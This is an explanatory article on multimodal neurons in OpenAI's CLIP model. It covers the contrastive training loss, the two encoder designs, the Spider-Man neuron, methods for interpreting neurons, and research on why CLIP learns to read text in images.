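# Multimodal neurons in CLIP and their responses to text and images

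## CLIP and the discovery of its multimodal neurons

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI announced in January 2021, is a model that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some units of the image encoder respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings, and images that show only a written word for it. They named these units multimodal neurons, after cells in the human brain that respond to both a person's face and their written name.

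The neurons are evidence of what a vision model learns from internet captions, including knowledge of public figures and stereotypes about groups of people. They also matter for security, because if a written word excites the same units as the object it names, someone can change how the model classifies an object by sticking the wrong word on it.

### Learning from captions

Before CLIP, most image classifiers learned from fixed lists of categories. More than 25,000 workers annotated the 14 million images in ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled pictures, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's post announcing the model. A classifier trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories can output only those 1,000 labels. CLIP learned from pictures that already had text beside them online. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021)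 gathered 400 million such pairs and trained the model to pick out each image's own caption from a batch of 32,768.

Training proceeds batch by batch. Take a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions. The image encoder turns image $i$ into an embedding, the text encoder does the same for caption $j$, and both embeddings are then scaled to length 1. The dot product of the two is their cosine similarity, $s_{ij}$. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The batch thus yields a table of $N \times N$ similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal. Training adjusts both encoders together so that the diagonal entries rise relative to the rest. The quantity that it lowers is the symmetric contrastive loss:

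$$L=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption when it compares image $i$ with every caption in the batch. The second is the probability that it gives to the right image when it compares caption $i$ with every image. The loss is called "symmetric" because it includes both comparisons. If the model could not tell the pairs apart, each probability would be 1 in 32,768 and the loss would be about 10.4. The loss would be 0 if the model were certain of every true pair.

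The symbol $\tau$ is the temperature, and the loss would hardly work without it. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, a narrow range for distinguishing one caption from 32,767 others. If $\tau$ were 1, the true caption would receive a probability of only about 0.02%, even if the true pair had the highest possible similarity and every wrong pair had the lowest. Dividing the similarities by a small $\tau$ stretches the differences between them. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and let training adjust it along with the model's other parameters, but capped $1/\tau$ at 100.

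The team had first tried something closer to captioning, in which the model predicts the caption word by word. Captions are hard to predict because people write all sorts of things next to a picture, and the approach proved difficult to scale. In small and medium-sized experiments, OpenAI found the contrastive task 4 to 10 times more efficient, as measured by how well the resulting model labelled ImageNet pictures. Goh and colleagues later looked for the same neurons in the abandoned captioning version.

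### Labelling a picture without further training

Because CLIP can match pictures to captions, it can also classify pictures. The user writes one caption for each candidate label, usually from a template such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns the captions into embeddings. CLIP outputs the label whose caption embedding is closest to the picture's embedding. This method is called zero-shot classification, and it requires no labelled examples of the new categories and no change to the model's weights.

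Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.27 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.23 with "a photo of a cat". The gap looks tiny. Multiplied by 100, though, the scores become 27 and 23, and the formula above (with two captions in place of a whole batch) gives

$$\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{23}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}}\approx 0.98$$

so CLIP reports "dog" with 98% and "cat" with 2%. At the temperature with which training began, 0.07, the same two similarities would have given 64% and 36%.

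These percentages depend on which captions the user offers. If the only options are "a photo of a cat" (0.23) and "a photo of a car" (again invented, 0.15), the model assigns more than 99.9% to the cat caption, even though the photo shows a dog. A high percentage means that one caption fits much better than the others, but it can still fit badly. In a real example from OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository, the model receives a diagram and the captions "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat". It assigns 99.3% to the first and less than half a percent to each of the others.

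### Two kinds of image encoder

OpenAI trained CLIP with two designs of image encoder, and the word "neuron" refers to a different part in each.

The first design is the ResNet, a convolutional network. Its first layer applies the same set of small filters at every position in the image, and each filter produces a map of how strongly each position matches its pattern. Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier ones. By the last block, the image has shrunk to a coarse grid with a long list of numbers at each position. In RN50x4 (a ResNet-50 scaled up about four times), the model that Goh and colleagues studied most closely, the list has 2,560 entries, one for each neuron. Each neuron has a value at every grid position, so getting a single activation for the whole image requires combining these values, for instance by averaging them.

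Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, use the neuron's value after the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Goh and colleagues also looked at values before the ReLU, because strongly negative ones were often interpretable too.

An ordinary ResNet would average the grid at this point. CLIP's version has an attention layer instead, which weights some positions more heavily than others. Following Bu and Gandelsman, write $x_p$ for the list of neuron values at grid position $p$, and let $x_0$ be one extra list, the average over all the positions (a small learned term marks each position). The embedding $y$ of an image is then

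$$y=\sum_{h}\sum_{p}\alpha_{h,p}\;x_p\,V_h$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, $\alpha_{h,p}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $p$ in this particular image, and $V_h$ is a fixed matrix belonging to that head. Once the weights are known, this is a plain sum, and every neuron of the last block contributes its own identifiable share to the embedding. These neurons are one step away from the output, which helps to explain why people looking for abstract concepts found them there.

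The second design is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, had introduced at Google a few months before CLIP. It divides an image into square patches, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder converts each patch into a vector, or token, and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. It then places an extra token, called the class token, at the start of the sequence. This token doesn't correspond to any part of the image and starts out the same for every image. The network's layers add information to it, and its final state, multiplied by one more matrix, is the embedding of the image.

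The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each with two stages. In the attention stage, information moves between positions. Every attention head computes, for each token, a weighted average over all the tokens and multiplies it by the head's own matrix, so that one head may carry information about colour to the class token while another carries information about shape. The second stage is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately. Neither stage overwrites its input. With $Z^{l}$ for the tokens after layer $l$, and with some rescaling steps left out,

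$$\hat Z^{l}=\text{Attention}^{l}(Z^{l-1})+Z^{l-1},\qquad Z^{l}=\text{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})+\hat Z^{l}$$

The residual stream is the running total that every stage adds to. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of transformers, describes layers as "reading" from the stream and "writing" back to it.

The final embedding is a sum of contributions, so researchers can remove them selectively to see which ones matter. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, did this on OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP trained on other data. They replaced the direct contribution of every MLP with its average over many images, which removes any information specific to an individual image. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.3% to 74.1% for the ViT-L/14 model. Doing the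 same to all the attention layers except the last four also changed accuracy little, but it collapsed when they included the last four. The late attention heads therefore supply almost all of what reaches the embedding directly.

This makes neurons harder to study, because a vision transformer's neurons are in its MLPs. They are the units of the MLP's middle layer, measured after its non-linear function, and each has a value at every token. The "Large" model has 4,096 of them in each of its 24 layers, or about 98,000 in total. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) therefore traced an indirect route, in which a neuron adds something to the residual stream and the attention heads of later layers pass it to the class token. In the 12-layer ViT-B/32, this route mattered most for neurons in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention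 layers with the largest direct effect.

A neuron in the last block of a ResNet and a neuron in a transformer's MLP have quite different positions in their networks and may not behave alike. In 2021, Goh and colleagues surveyed the final convolutional layer of four CLIP ResNets, so their findings may not apply to the vision transformers that later became more common.

### The Spider-Man neuron

Two observations led to the discovery. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that the model was learning to read. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh then looked through the pictures that most strongly activate individual neurons and found that those for neuron 244, in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, all related to Spider-Man.

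The Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of people in the Spider-Man costume, photographs of spiders, comic-book panels, drawings, spider-shaped icons and images of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues add that it also responds to Peter Parker, the hero's civilian identity, and to other heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man films and comics. These images are connected by a name and a body of popular culture, since a red mask, a spider and a printed word have no outline, colour or texture in common.

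For contrast, Goh and colleagues show neuron 483 from Inception v1, an earlier classifier that Google researchers trained on ImageNet. This neuron detects people and responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The example is an illustration and not a controlled comparison, because the Inception neuron detects people in general while the CLIP neuron responds to a single character, and the two networks differ in size, training data and training task. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models may contain undiscovered multimodal neurons.

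When Goh and colleagues write that a neuron responds to text, they mean words visible in an image, not input to CLIP's text encoder. To test whether neuron 244 responds to the word "spider", one draws the word on a blank background and gives the picture to the image encoder. Typing "spider" into the text encoder would produce an embedding but would not activate neuron 244, which is in the image encoder. The loss directly rewards placing that embedding near those of spider photographs, but it does not explicitly reward reading words in images.

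Later papers have sometimes defined "multimodal" differently. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) studies units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. It obtains a visual and a textual description of each unit and labels the unit multimodal if the cosine similarity between the two descriptions is above 0.8 according to both CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN. This criterion measures how closely the descriptions agree in meaning, whereas the 2021 term refers to what a unit responds to when it is shown photographs, drawings and rendered words.

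A facet is one of the distinct kinds of image to which a neuron responds, such as faces, logos or words. A neuron is monosemantic if all its facets belong to one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Goh and colleagues describe a polysemantic unit in Inception v1 that responds to cars and to the heads of cats. Having many facets therefore does not make a neuron polysemantic. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement of the findings, describes most neurons in RN50x4 as readily interpretable and as extreme examples of units with many facets. Classifying a neuron still takes judgement, because a list of its activations cannot settle whether spiders and Spider-Man are one concept or two closely linked ones.

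### Why captions would produce such neurons

Goh and colleagues attribute the multimodal neurons to CLIP's training task. Networks trained on language were already known to develop features for broad topics, which respond to any of a group of words that appear in similar contexts. CLIP's text encoder processes captions, so it can be expected to develop such features too. But the task requires the two encoders to produce matching embeddings, so either the text encoder loses its topic features or the image encoder develops visual counterparts. The multimodal neurons suggest that the second happens. Goh and colleagues call this "inverse grounding", because researchers had hoped that images would give language models a better grasp of the physical world, whereas in CLIP language makes a vision model more abstract.

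A film still, a comic panel and a book cover that shows only a title may all have captions containing "Spider-Man". The text encoder gives those captions similar embeddings. To keep the loss low, the image encoder must give the three pictures similar embeddings too, even though they have almost no pixels in common. A unit near the end of the network that is active for all three helps it do this. Such a unit would naturally also respond to things that tend to occur in the same captions, such as the villains. For this reason, the authors prefer to think of the neurons as a visual version of a topic feature and avoid the label "concept neurons", which they fear would tempt people to read too much into them.

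Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every size of CLIP they examined, so the neurons are not an accident of one training run. They also looked at an earlier version of the model, trained to predict captions word by word, and its features seemed "pretty similar". This second result is more informative because it indicates that the contrastive loss is not essential and that learning from captions in some form may be enough. However, the comparison was informal and no measurement supports it. Both versions also learned from captions, so isolating the cause would require training the same network on the same pictures without captions, which the 2021 paper does not do. This explanation fits the observations, but Goh and colleagues present it only as something that seems natural in retrospect.

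Inverse grounding explains why the image encoder has abstract, language-like features at all, but the training task alone does not explain why Spider-Man gets a neuron and San Francisco does not. The loss constrains the embedding as a whole, not how the encoder produces it. The encoder could just as well spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, none of which would mean anything on its own, and this seems to happen for many concepts. Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. OpenAI staff noticed that the model could often tell that their own photographs came from San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron. They also could not break the city down into neurons for ideas like "California" and "city".

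## How researchers work out what a neuron responds to

A neuron's activation is a single unlabelled number. To describe neuron 244 as a Spider-Man neuron, researchers had to choose what to show it and then interpret its activations. Goh and colleagues first surveyed the thousands of neurons with quick tools and reserved slow hand-labelling for a few of special interest. Each tool misses different things, so a description is more reliable when several tools support it.

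### The most activating images

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the encoder, sort them by the neuron's activation and look at the top few, known as dataset examples. This doesn't require guessing in advance what the neuron might respond to. Researchers found the Spider-Man neuron this way.

The top images may share more than the feature that activates the neuron. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, encountered this problem with sparse-autoencoder units from two image encoders, one of which, SigLIP, is closely related to CLIP. For one unit, a language model that saw only the top images wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". When the team artificially activated the unit while the encoder processed a blank white image, the language model described tangled branches with small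 berries but no bird.

The team also inspected the 300 units on which the two kinds of description differed most. In the other encoder, from the model InternVL3, 125 of the top-image descriptions named an animal when the unit responded to the background, even though a heat map on each image marked the active region. Hiding the inactive parts of the images cut the number to 19. The error is presumably rarer overall, since these units were selected for the greatest disagreement. However, in preliminary experiments for *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, blacking out the inactive patches made judgments by CLIP and ALIGN less reliable, so that paper's team blurred the patches instead.

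### Feature visualization

Feature visualization creates an image that strongly activates a neuron, instead of searching for one. The computer starts from random noise. At each step, it calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it. After many steps, the noise becomes a picture of what activates the neuron. If the neuron responds to branches, nothing in this process would add a bird just because birds often sit near them.

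Visualizations helped explain the Inception v1 unit that responds to both cars and cats' heads. They contained a complete cat's head with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car, so Goh and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to two separate things rather than to one shape that headlights and cats' eyes share.

Synthetic pictures can also mislead. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared how ordinary networks process natural images and feature visualizations of the same class. If the visualization of a "cat" unit captured what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat. The visualizations mostly activated different ones.

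People also learn less from synthetic pictures, called feature visualizations, than from real photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested units from nine models, including a CLIP ResNet-50 and a CLIP vision transformer. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did the opposite, then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it more. With real photographs as references, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse with feature visualizations for every model.

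Goh and colleagues struggled to make the method work on the largest CLIP models and never found out why. *VITAL* (2025) produces pictures that are easier to understand by matching the network's internal activations to those that real images cause, but it leaves CLIP's vision transformers to future work.

### Drawing one facet at a time

When a neuron has many facets, the optimization tends either to draw several on top of each other or to show only one. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) sorts a neuron's top images into clusters and makes a separate picture for each, though one of the published pictures still seems to combine a turtle and a scuba diver. Goh and colleagues developed a different method, faceted feature visualization, in which the researcher chooses the facet beforehand.

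The first step is to collect images on a theme, such as faces, text, logos or architecture. The researcher passes them through the lower layers of the network, along with a set of generic natural images, and trains a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. A linear probe is a simple classifier that gives each intermediate activation a weight and adds up the results. A positive weight means that the activation is typical of the theme. The last step is to optimize an image $x$ as before, but with an extra term in the quantity to maximize:

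$$f(g(x)) + w\cdot\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

The function $g$ represents the lower layers, which turn the image into a list of intermediate activations, and $f$ represents the rest of the computation, which turns that list into the chosen neuron's activation. The first term, $f(g(x))$, is therefore the ordinary feature visualization objective. The list $w$ holds the probe's weights. The gradient $\nabla f(g(x))$ is a list of the same length, and each entry is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes with the corresponding intermediate activation. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry.

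Each entry of $g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))$ roughly measures how much one intermediate activation contributes to the neuron's activation. The second term is large when the contributing activations are also typical of the theme.

Goh and colleagues found that including the gradient gave far better pictures than a simpler version that adds only $w\cdot g(x)$. They believe this is because the gradient filters out features that don't affect the neuron. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron responds to happiness and the theme is faces. One intermediate unit detects ears and has an activation of 5, but it doesn't affect the neuron, so its gradient is 0. Another detects smiles, with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5. The probe gives both a weight of 1, since ears and smiles are equally typical of faces. The simpler version adds $5+2=7$, and more ears would raise this total as much as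 a broader smile would. With the gradient, the term is $5\times0+2\times0.5=1$, and only the smile contributes.

The researcher chooses the theme, which limits what can be concluded from the picture. The face theme pushes any neuron's picture towards a face, so a face in the picture is weak evidence that the neuron responds to faces. The facial expression is more informative. The pictures for CLIP's emotion neurons showed smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock, depending on the neuron.

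### Ranking rendered words

To test how a neuron responds to text alone, researchers render each word in an English word list as an image, feed the images to the image encoder and rank the words by how strongly they activate the neuron. One neuron that responds to the colour yellow also responds to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

Ranking words by how strongly they activate a neuron takes little compute and covers words that might never appear in a collection of photographs. However, every neuron has a top word, even one that barely responds to text, so the size of the activation matters as well as the rank. The ranking can also reflect spelling instead of meaning. For example, the activation of CLIP's "-ing" detector depends roughly on how many letters would have to change to produce the target string. The common theme of a list may also be easy to miss, as when "hockey"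 ranks high for a Canada neuron.

### Searching for a caption

The fourth tool uses CLIP's text encoder. Write $x$ for the list of neuron activations in the last block of the image encoder and $t$ for the embedding of a caption. If one ignores where in the image each neuron is active, the match between image and caption is approximately

$$\frac{x^{\top}W\,t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix and the double bars denote the length of a list. Now suppose that only neuron $k$ is active. The expression reduces to the $k$-th entry of $Wt$ divided by the length of $t$, which depends only on the caption. The researcher searches for the text that makes this value as large as possible by hill climbing: change the text a little, keep the change if the value rises, and repeat.

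The results are partly gibberish but often recognisable. The text for a "shocked" neuron begins with "omg!", the text for a "sleepy" neuron includes "in a deep sleep", and the text for a prison-related neuron is "mason correctional corrections". Goh and colleagues picked their emotion examples from a set of 28, so the typical result may be less clear. They also call the approximation "somewhat extreme".

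Unlike the other tools, this search shows how a neuron affects the output, by finding which captions the model favours when the neuron is active. Those captions may not describe what activates the neuron. In related work on emotion words, Goh and colleagues tested such effects directly. They gave the encoder a blank image and artificially raised the activation of the neuron that their formula tied most strongly to a word. The score for that word went up.

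### Weak and negative responses

The images that activate a neuron most give little idea of how it responds to other images, most of which activate it only moderately or not at all. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by switching off one neuron at a time and recording the effect on the network's accuracy and loss for each of 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images for about 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, a response that its top images would not reveal.

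Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar gap in human understanding when they repeated their test on the ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50 with slightly less extreme photographs, such as those at the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. People's accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance when feature visualizations were the guide.

In CLIP, the weaker responses often show what the model associates with a subject. A "morning" neuron responds weakly to pictures of breakfast, and the Donald Trump neuron responds weakly to his vice-president, Mike Pence. Strongly negative values tend to come from something like the concept's opposite.

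A neuron responds negatively to content that lowers its activation. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen when a neuron receives a positive connection from a unit that detects one thing and a negative connection from a unit that detects another. The neuron is then most active when the first thing is present and the second is absent. Feature visualization that maximizes the activation produces images without the second thing, so it cannot reveal it. Hesse and colleagues therefore minimize the neuron's value instead. They do this before the ReLU, because after it a strongly suppressed neuron would look the same as an inactive one.

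### Conditional probability plots

To study a neuron's whole range of activations, Goh and colleagues used conditional probability plots, which show the share of images in each category at each level of activation. They divided the range between the neuron's most negative and most positive activations into equal intervals and collected the same number of images for each. The images came from a validation set with the same distribution as CLIP's training data, and the researchers had to check millions of them to fill the extreme intervals. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations, so that they could not influence the labels. This meant labeling more than 1,500 images in total, which is why the researchers did it for only a few neurons.

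These plots are easy to misread because the levels contain very different numbers of images. Suppose that a data set of a million images includes 1,000 pictures of lighthouses, and that a neuron responds to them as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Activation | Images | Lighthouses | Share of lighthouses | Expected among 50 labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 95 | 95% | 47.5 |
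| Medium | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 1.5 |
| Near zero | 989,900 | 605 | 0.06% | 0.03 |

Only 95 of the 1,000 lighthouses activate the neuron strongly, and 605 leave it near zero. The plot would almost certainly show none of those 605, because nearly a million other images also leave the neuron near zero. At the high level, it would show lighthouses almost everywhere, so a reader could easily conclude that the neuron detects lighthouses reliably. The plot measures precision (95% of the strongly activating images are lighthouses) but not recall (only 9.5% of lighthouses activate the neuron strongly).

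To measure a neuron's recall for a subject, researchers work in the opposite order, first gathering pictures of the subject and then measuring how strongly the neuron activates on each. Goh and colleagues did this for the Trump neuron with pictures of named people from an image search, although search results may not be typical.

### Automated descriptions

Hand-labelling thousands of neurons is impractical, so researchers have tried to automate the descriptions. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, did this for the first 512 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of a CLIP ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 100 most activating images from a set of one million and kept the 36 most similar to one another. They arranged these in a grid and asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, what the images had in common. An earlier system, MILAN, had labelled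 168 of the 512 neurons "text", whereas GPT-4V could often name the specific word or subject, such as video games.

The team then tested each description on new pictures. A language model listed closely related concepts, and an image generator drew 50 examples of the proposed concept and 50 counterexamples. The score was the fraction of example–counterexample pairs in which the example activated the neuron more, so chance would give 0.5. The description of neuron 11, "nfl team merchandise", scored 0.984 against counterexamples such as tennis merchandise. Close counterexamples make this a stricter test than random pictures would. The earlier filtering step is a weakness, though, because keeping only similar images can remove those that show a neuron's second meaning before GPT-4V sees them.

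Later tests have been more demanding. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers whether a description applied to images from across a neuron's activation range, then estimated the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activation. Five leading methods averaged between 0.12 and 0.19 on two ImageNet models, where a perfect description would score 1. Workers' mistakes probably lowered these figures somewhat. Surprisingly, the two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attributed this partly to those methods' reliance on the images that activate a neuron most, which leads to overly specific descriptions. A version of Oikarinen and Weng's method, which fits descriptions to all of a neuron's activations, scored highest. *Line of Sight* (2025) similarly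 shows people examples from every tenth of a unit's activation range in a vision-language model.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single guess with a series of experiments. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws it, and the neuron's response guides the next proposal. Over ten rounds, one neuron's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, a generated picture of the final concept activated the neuron more than a comparison image about 95% of the time. But the correlation between the description and the neuron's activation on real images stayed below 0.1 for every model, so a description can score well on the first test and still predict little about how the neuron responds to real images. The models were ImageNet and Places classifiers and the image encoder DINOv3, not CLIP.

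Ferrando and colleagues' blank-image method doesn't use top images, but it works best when combined with them. For the SigLIP encoder, pictures generated from the method's descriptions activated the right unit more than random photographs did in 68% of cases, compared with 79% for descriptions from top images with heat maps. The figure rose to 84% when the language model saw the top images while the team boosted the unit.

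## Why CLIP learns to read text in images

CLIP's loss rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption, and reading text in the image is often the easiest way to do that. Suppose a training batch contains 50 book covers. A model that recognises book covers but can't read the titles can at best narrow the right caption down to 50 candidates, which leaves a loss of about $\log 50 \approx 3.9$ for each cover. If the model can read the titles, that loss can fall almost to zero.

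Reading text also helps CLIP match photographs of ordinary objects to their captions, because jars, shop fronts and road signs often carry the name of the thing in the picture. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) suspect that this is why the model confuses objects with their written names.

### Captions that repeat the printed words

Captions of web images often repeat words printed in the image. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on the nearly two billion images of LAION-2B, an open collection of captioned web pictures. They found text in 54.6% of the images. In about 60% of the images with text, the caption shared at least one word with the image, and the team calls these parrot captions. Across the whole collection, 15.4% of caption words also appeared in the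 image, or 30.5% when small spelling differences were allowed because the software sometimes misreads letters.

These figures are probably higher than they would be for OpenAI's training data. LAION's creators used CLIP to filter their collection, discarding pairs with a similarity below 0.28, and a model that can read text gives higher scores to pairs whose image contains the words of the caption. Lin and colleagues also examined CC12M, a smaller collection whose creators selected pairs by rules rather than with CLIP. In CC12M, 37% of images contained text, and only 6.2% of caption words matched it exactly (16.8% with the looser count). Parrot captions are therefore common in web data even without CLIP filtering, but less common than in LAION.

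To see how much printed words matter to CLIP, the team erased them from the images and used software to fill in the gaps from the surrounding pixels. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model to score each image against its caption before and after. As a control, the team erased areas of the same shapes as the text in other images.

| Image | Mean similarity to its caption |
|---|---|
| With its text intact | 0.336 |
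| Words shared with the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Control for those words | 0.334 |
| All text erased | 0.297 |
| Control for all text | 0.326 |

Erasing the shared words lowered the similarity by 0.037, compared with 0.002 for the control. CLIP multiplies similarities by up to 100 before comparing captions. At the maximum, a loss of 0.037 cuts the odds of the right caption against any one wrong caption by a factor of about 40, if the wrong caption's similarity stays the same. Some images matched their captions better without the text, since a watermark or a name printed on a bag can reduce the match.

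### Training with and without printed words

Erasing text from images shows that a trained model relies on it. To find out whether the training data causes this, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on different selections from LAION-2B and kept everything else the same. Models trained only on images with text were the best at matching rendered words to the same words typed into the text encoder, but they were poor at almost everything else. With 12 million pairs and a ResNet-50 encoder, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 36.0% for the model trained on a random selection, 40.9% for the one trained on images without text, and 12.9% for the one trained only on images with text.

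The drop in accuracy came mainly from captions that repeated the text in the images. The ResNet-50 reached 19.3% on ImageNet when trained on three million images that all contained text but whose captions repeated none of it, close to the 20.4% it reached with a random selection of the same size. When every caption word also appeared in the image, accuracy was 1.2%. A model can match such pairs by their letters alone, so training on them does little to teach it what a dog looks like.

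Parrot captions can help with tasks that involve reading. The team trained BLIP, a related model that can answer questions about pictures, on either a random selection of images or only images with text. Training only on images with text gave higher accuracy on questions about printed text (19.1% versus 15.4%) but lower accuracy on ordinary questions (68.9% versus 71.1%).

Finally, the team trained a CLIP model on 100 million pairs after removing every image in which the software had detected text. The average similarity between a word rendered as an image and the same word as text was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's model. The new model's ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 52.6% compared with 63.3%, but it was trained on a quarter as many different pairs.

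Reading comes fairly late in training. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) saved copies of their own CLIP models during training and tested each copy on matching 3,000 images of rendered captions with the typed versions. The models could hardly do it at first, then improved abruptly after about 200 million training examples, while their ImageNet accuracy had been rising steadily from the start. Park and colleagues think the contrastive loss favours general visual content first. As the book covers suggest, this may be because telling covers from dogs rules out most of the wrong captions in a batch, and reading helps only once the model has to tell one cover from another.

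However, captions are not the only possible way for a model to learn to read. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested eleven vision models trained without captions or labels. The two largest DINOv3 models, from a family trained mostly on pictures from public Instagram posts, represented images of words partly by the words' meaning. A third model did so weakly, and the other eight did not. Nobody knows yet how DINOv3 learned this, but it could be from the scenes around the words or from other words in the same picture. Lin and colleagues' experiments are still good evidence about CLIP, but they don't show that a model needs captions to learn what written words mean.

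### Letters or meanings

A model could match an image of the word "playground" to the typed word by its letters, without representing what a playground is. Materzyńska and colleagues separated matching letters from representing meaning in two experiments on a CLIP ViT-B/32.

In the first experiment, they discarded the text encoder. They rendered the name of every category as black text on white, passed these pictures through the image encoder, and labelled each test photograph with the rendered name whose embedding was closest. Matching spellings could help only if the photograph itself contained the word. The method labelled 15.58% of photographs correctly on Places365, a set of 365 kinds of scene, and 10.58% on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Guessing would give about 0.3% and 0.1%. Ordinary zero-shot classification with a plain caption gives 37.25% and 56.72%, so the image encoder links photographs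 to pictures of written words, but much more weakly than CLIP links photographs to text captions, which it is directly trained to do.

Some of the successes may come from matching letters, since a photograph of a bakery may well include a sign with the word "bakery". Gjølbye and colleagues reduced this effect by preferring ImageNet categories whose photographs contain little text. They averaged the embeddings of about 50 photographs for each of the 1,000 categories and compared these averages with the embeddings of 200 rendered names. In a CLIP model, the right category was among the ten closest for 85.5% of the names. Averaging the photographs and accepting any of the ten closest categories make this test much easier than labelling single photographs, but signs in the photographs are unlikely to explain such a high figure.

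In the second experiment, Materzyńska and colleagues brought back the text encoder and tested spelling. They rendered 20,000 English words and 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters as images, then tested whether CLIP could match each image to its typed version among the 20,000 candidates of the same kind. It succeeded for 76.38% of the real words and 61.77% of the nonsense strings. When matching typed strings to images, it succeeded for 91.46% and 79.19%, respectively.

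A random string has no meaning and has probably never appeared in a training image, so CLIP must be able to represent letter sequences themselves. The advantage of about 15 points for real words could come from CLIP having seen their spellings far more often, rather than from their meaning.

Park and colleagues found a similar imbalance with whole captions. Their models matched more than 70% of rendered captions to the typed versions, but only about 10% to a photograph of the scene described, even after a billion training examples. A larger model matched 20% to photographs. The models also learned to match rendered captions to typed text before they learned to match them to photographs.

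### Words as points in the image encoder

If the image encoder represents what words mean, words with related meanings should have similar activations. Goh and colleagues tested this with image-based word embeddings. They rendered a word, recorded the activations $a(w)$ that the picture produced, and subtracted the average over the $N$ words of a large English word list:

$$v(w)=a(w)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u}a(u)$$

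Without the subtraction, almost any two words would look alike, because both are black letters on a white background. In an example with invented numbers, the first of three neurons responds to black text on white, and two unrelated words have activations of (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99. Subtracting the average over all words, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose similarity is 0.

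The nearest neighbours of a few words, as Goh and colleagues list them, show what is left:

| Word | Some of its nearest neighbours in CLIP's image encoder |
|---|---|
| France | French, Francis, Paris, Les, Des, Pairs, Notre |
| Jesus | Christ, God, Bible, Praise, Gospel, Baptist |
| xbox | Gaming, Nintendo, Playstation, Box, Lightbox, Sony |

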